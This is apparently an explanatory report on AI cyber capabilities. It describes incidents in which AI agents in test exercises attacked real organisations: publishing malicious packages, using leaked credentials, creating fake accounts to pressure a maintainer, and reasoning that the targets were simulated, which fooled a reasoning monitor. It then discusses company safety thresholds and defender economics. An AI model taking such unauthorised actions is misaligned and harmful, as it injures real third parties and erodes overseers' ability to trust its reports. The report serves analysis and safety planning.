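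In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a real security company's database. The model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

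Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. The models did not try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise.

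UK AISI discovered a separate incident on 28 July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, and had switched off some safety filters. Its *Incident Report* found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, or 21% of that model's 43 runs. The other models together had one such run in 79. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved.

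UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up experiments in which the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

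The combination of technical skill and poor judgement fits the uneven profile that the verifiability explanation predicts. A program can easily check whether an agent has retrieved the hidden data, but it is harder to check whether the agent should have doubted its permission to attack. Anthropic's search for a cause gives this explanation only limited support. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its reinforcement learning runs, but the rate did not rise during training, and it found no single root cause.

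Training can reduce the problem. In Anthropic's tests, more practice aimed at good behaviour lowered the rate of biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

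For security planners, the incidents add the agent itself to the list of possible attackers, even when its user has an innocent purpose. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on it afterwards. But one set of monitors, which reviewed the models' written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Comparing an agent's actions with a list of permitted targets is safer than relying on its own account of them.

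### How companies set their thresholds

AI companies turn threat models into commitments through their safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability. The table summarises the thresholds for cyber ability and AI research. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries, and Anthropic's entry for cyber ability, come from frameworks published in 2025.

| Company | Cyber ability | AI research |
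|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" if a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or can automate finding and exploiting important flaws; "Critical" if it can do this against many hardened critical systems without human help | "High" if it is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant; "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any team improving Google's algorithms at a competitive cost |
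| Anthropic | No formal threshold, but a commitment to investigate and to consider restricting access | Progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, so testers can check them fairly directly. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on how much harm the model would add, which also depends on the attackers' skill and the state of the defences. The same model could therefore cross that threshold in one year but not in another, depending on whether defenders had fallen behind. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos is an example of the restricted access its policy had mentioned.

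Thresholds for AI research are harder to apply than cyber thresholds. A company can compare a model with an imaginary assistant only by judgement, and it can measure an acceleration in research only after it has begun. For example, METR's range of plausible values for Anthropic's acceleration extended above and below Anthropic's threshold. Cyber thresholds can therefore give a clearer warning, even though an unnoticed acceleration of AI research might have larger consequences.

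None of these thresholds measures whether a model checks that it has permission to attack. A company could correctly estimate Mythos 5's technical skill and still be surprised by the incidents, as Anthropic was. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

### Whether separate thresholds still make sense

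If a general factor drives AI progress in every field, a company might not need a separate threshold for each one. A model that became dangerous in cyber operations would soon become dangerous in biology and AI research too, so the company could use one overall score to monitor all three risks.

The overall score would be a useful early warning but a poor basis for choosing safeguards. Even when test scores are strongly correlated, a model may reach the dangerous level in some fields before others. Different risks also need different safeguards. Restricting a model to trusted software maintainers might help with cyber risks but do nothing to stop an agent from tampering with experiments inside the company.

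Open-weight models provide only slight evidence that general ability and cyber ability are separate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general ability, measured in May, and a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability, measured in October. If both depended on a single underlying ability, the two lags should be about equal. However, the different dates and models could explain the difference, and AISI's range of four to seven months for cyber ability includes both figures.

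Automating either cyber attacks or AI research requires agents that can work with large amounts of code for a long time. So a model that passes the threshold for one is more likely to be near the threshold for the other than near one for laboratory work. Companies could use a rise in the overall score to trigger tests in every field, and a rise in coding ability to trigger earlier tests for cyber attacks and the automation of research. The results in each field would then determine the safeguards.

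### The case that defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same coding skill as attackers, and they have some advantages. A company can search its own private code, test a program before releasing it and repair the flaws it finds. Attackers have to find a flaw that the defenders missed and exploit it before it is fixed.

The evidence so far gives this view some support. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher also judged that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. That was in July, before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Open models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, since a small company can run one on private code without asking for access.

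Cisco Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. Whether software then becomes safer depends on how many new flaws programmers add. In a simple model, the number of flaws settles at

remaining flaws = new flaws per month / share of remaining flaws fixed per month

Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month and the owners fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. The number of unfixed flaws settles at 20 / 0.1 = 200. If AI lets the owners fix 40% each month, that number falls to 50. But if AI also leads programmers to write four times as much code with the same rate of flaws, it returns to 80 / 0.4 = 200. Defenders gain in the long run only if AI speeds up repair more than it speeds up the writing of faulty code.

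How long attackers benefit from the gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities depends on what causes it. If the gap exists only because companies have put more effort into finding vulnerabilities, they could narrow it within a few budget cycles by paying for people and tools to review reports and write fixes. Owners of private systems may also benefit from training a model on their own code and records of past failures. Open-source projects lack this advantage because attackers can read the same code.

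If AI is worse at fixing flaws than finding them because fixes are harder to check, its repairs should improve as people build better checks. After each fix, a program could replay every known attack and compare the software's ordinary behaviour before and after the change. Computer-checked proofs could go further, because a proof can cover every possible input. AI is already very good at writing such proofs in mathematics. For small, critical programs whose correct behaviour people can state exactly, proofs could make a fix as easy to check as a flaw. This would be much harder for a large office system whose owners have never written down everything it should do.

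The substrate argument implies that AI will stay good at code, but it is no reason to expect fixing vulnerabilities to lag behind finding them, since both involve working on programs. It therefore does little to help planners judge whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Even if repairs improve, organisations will still have to install them. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and to check whether an intruder had already got in. Cornelißen suggests that other organisations use the agency's four questions to set priorities: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. However quickly AI writes an update, a hospital may still have to wait to install it until it can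 safely take the machine out of service.
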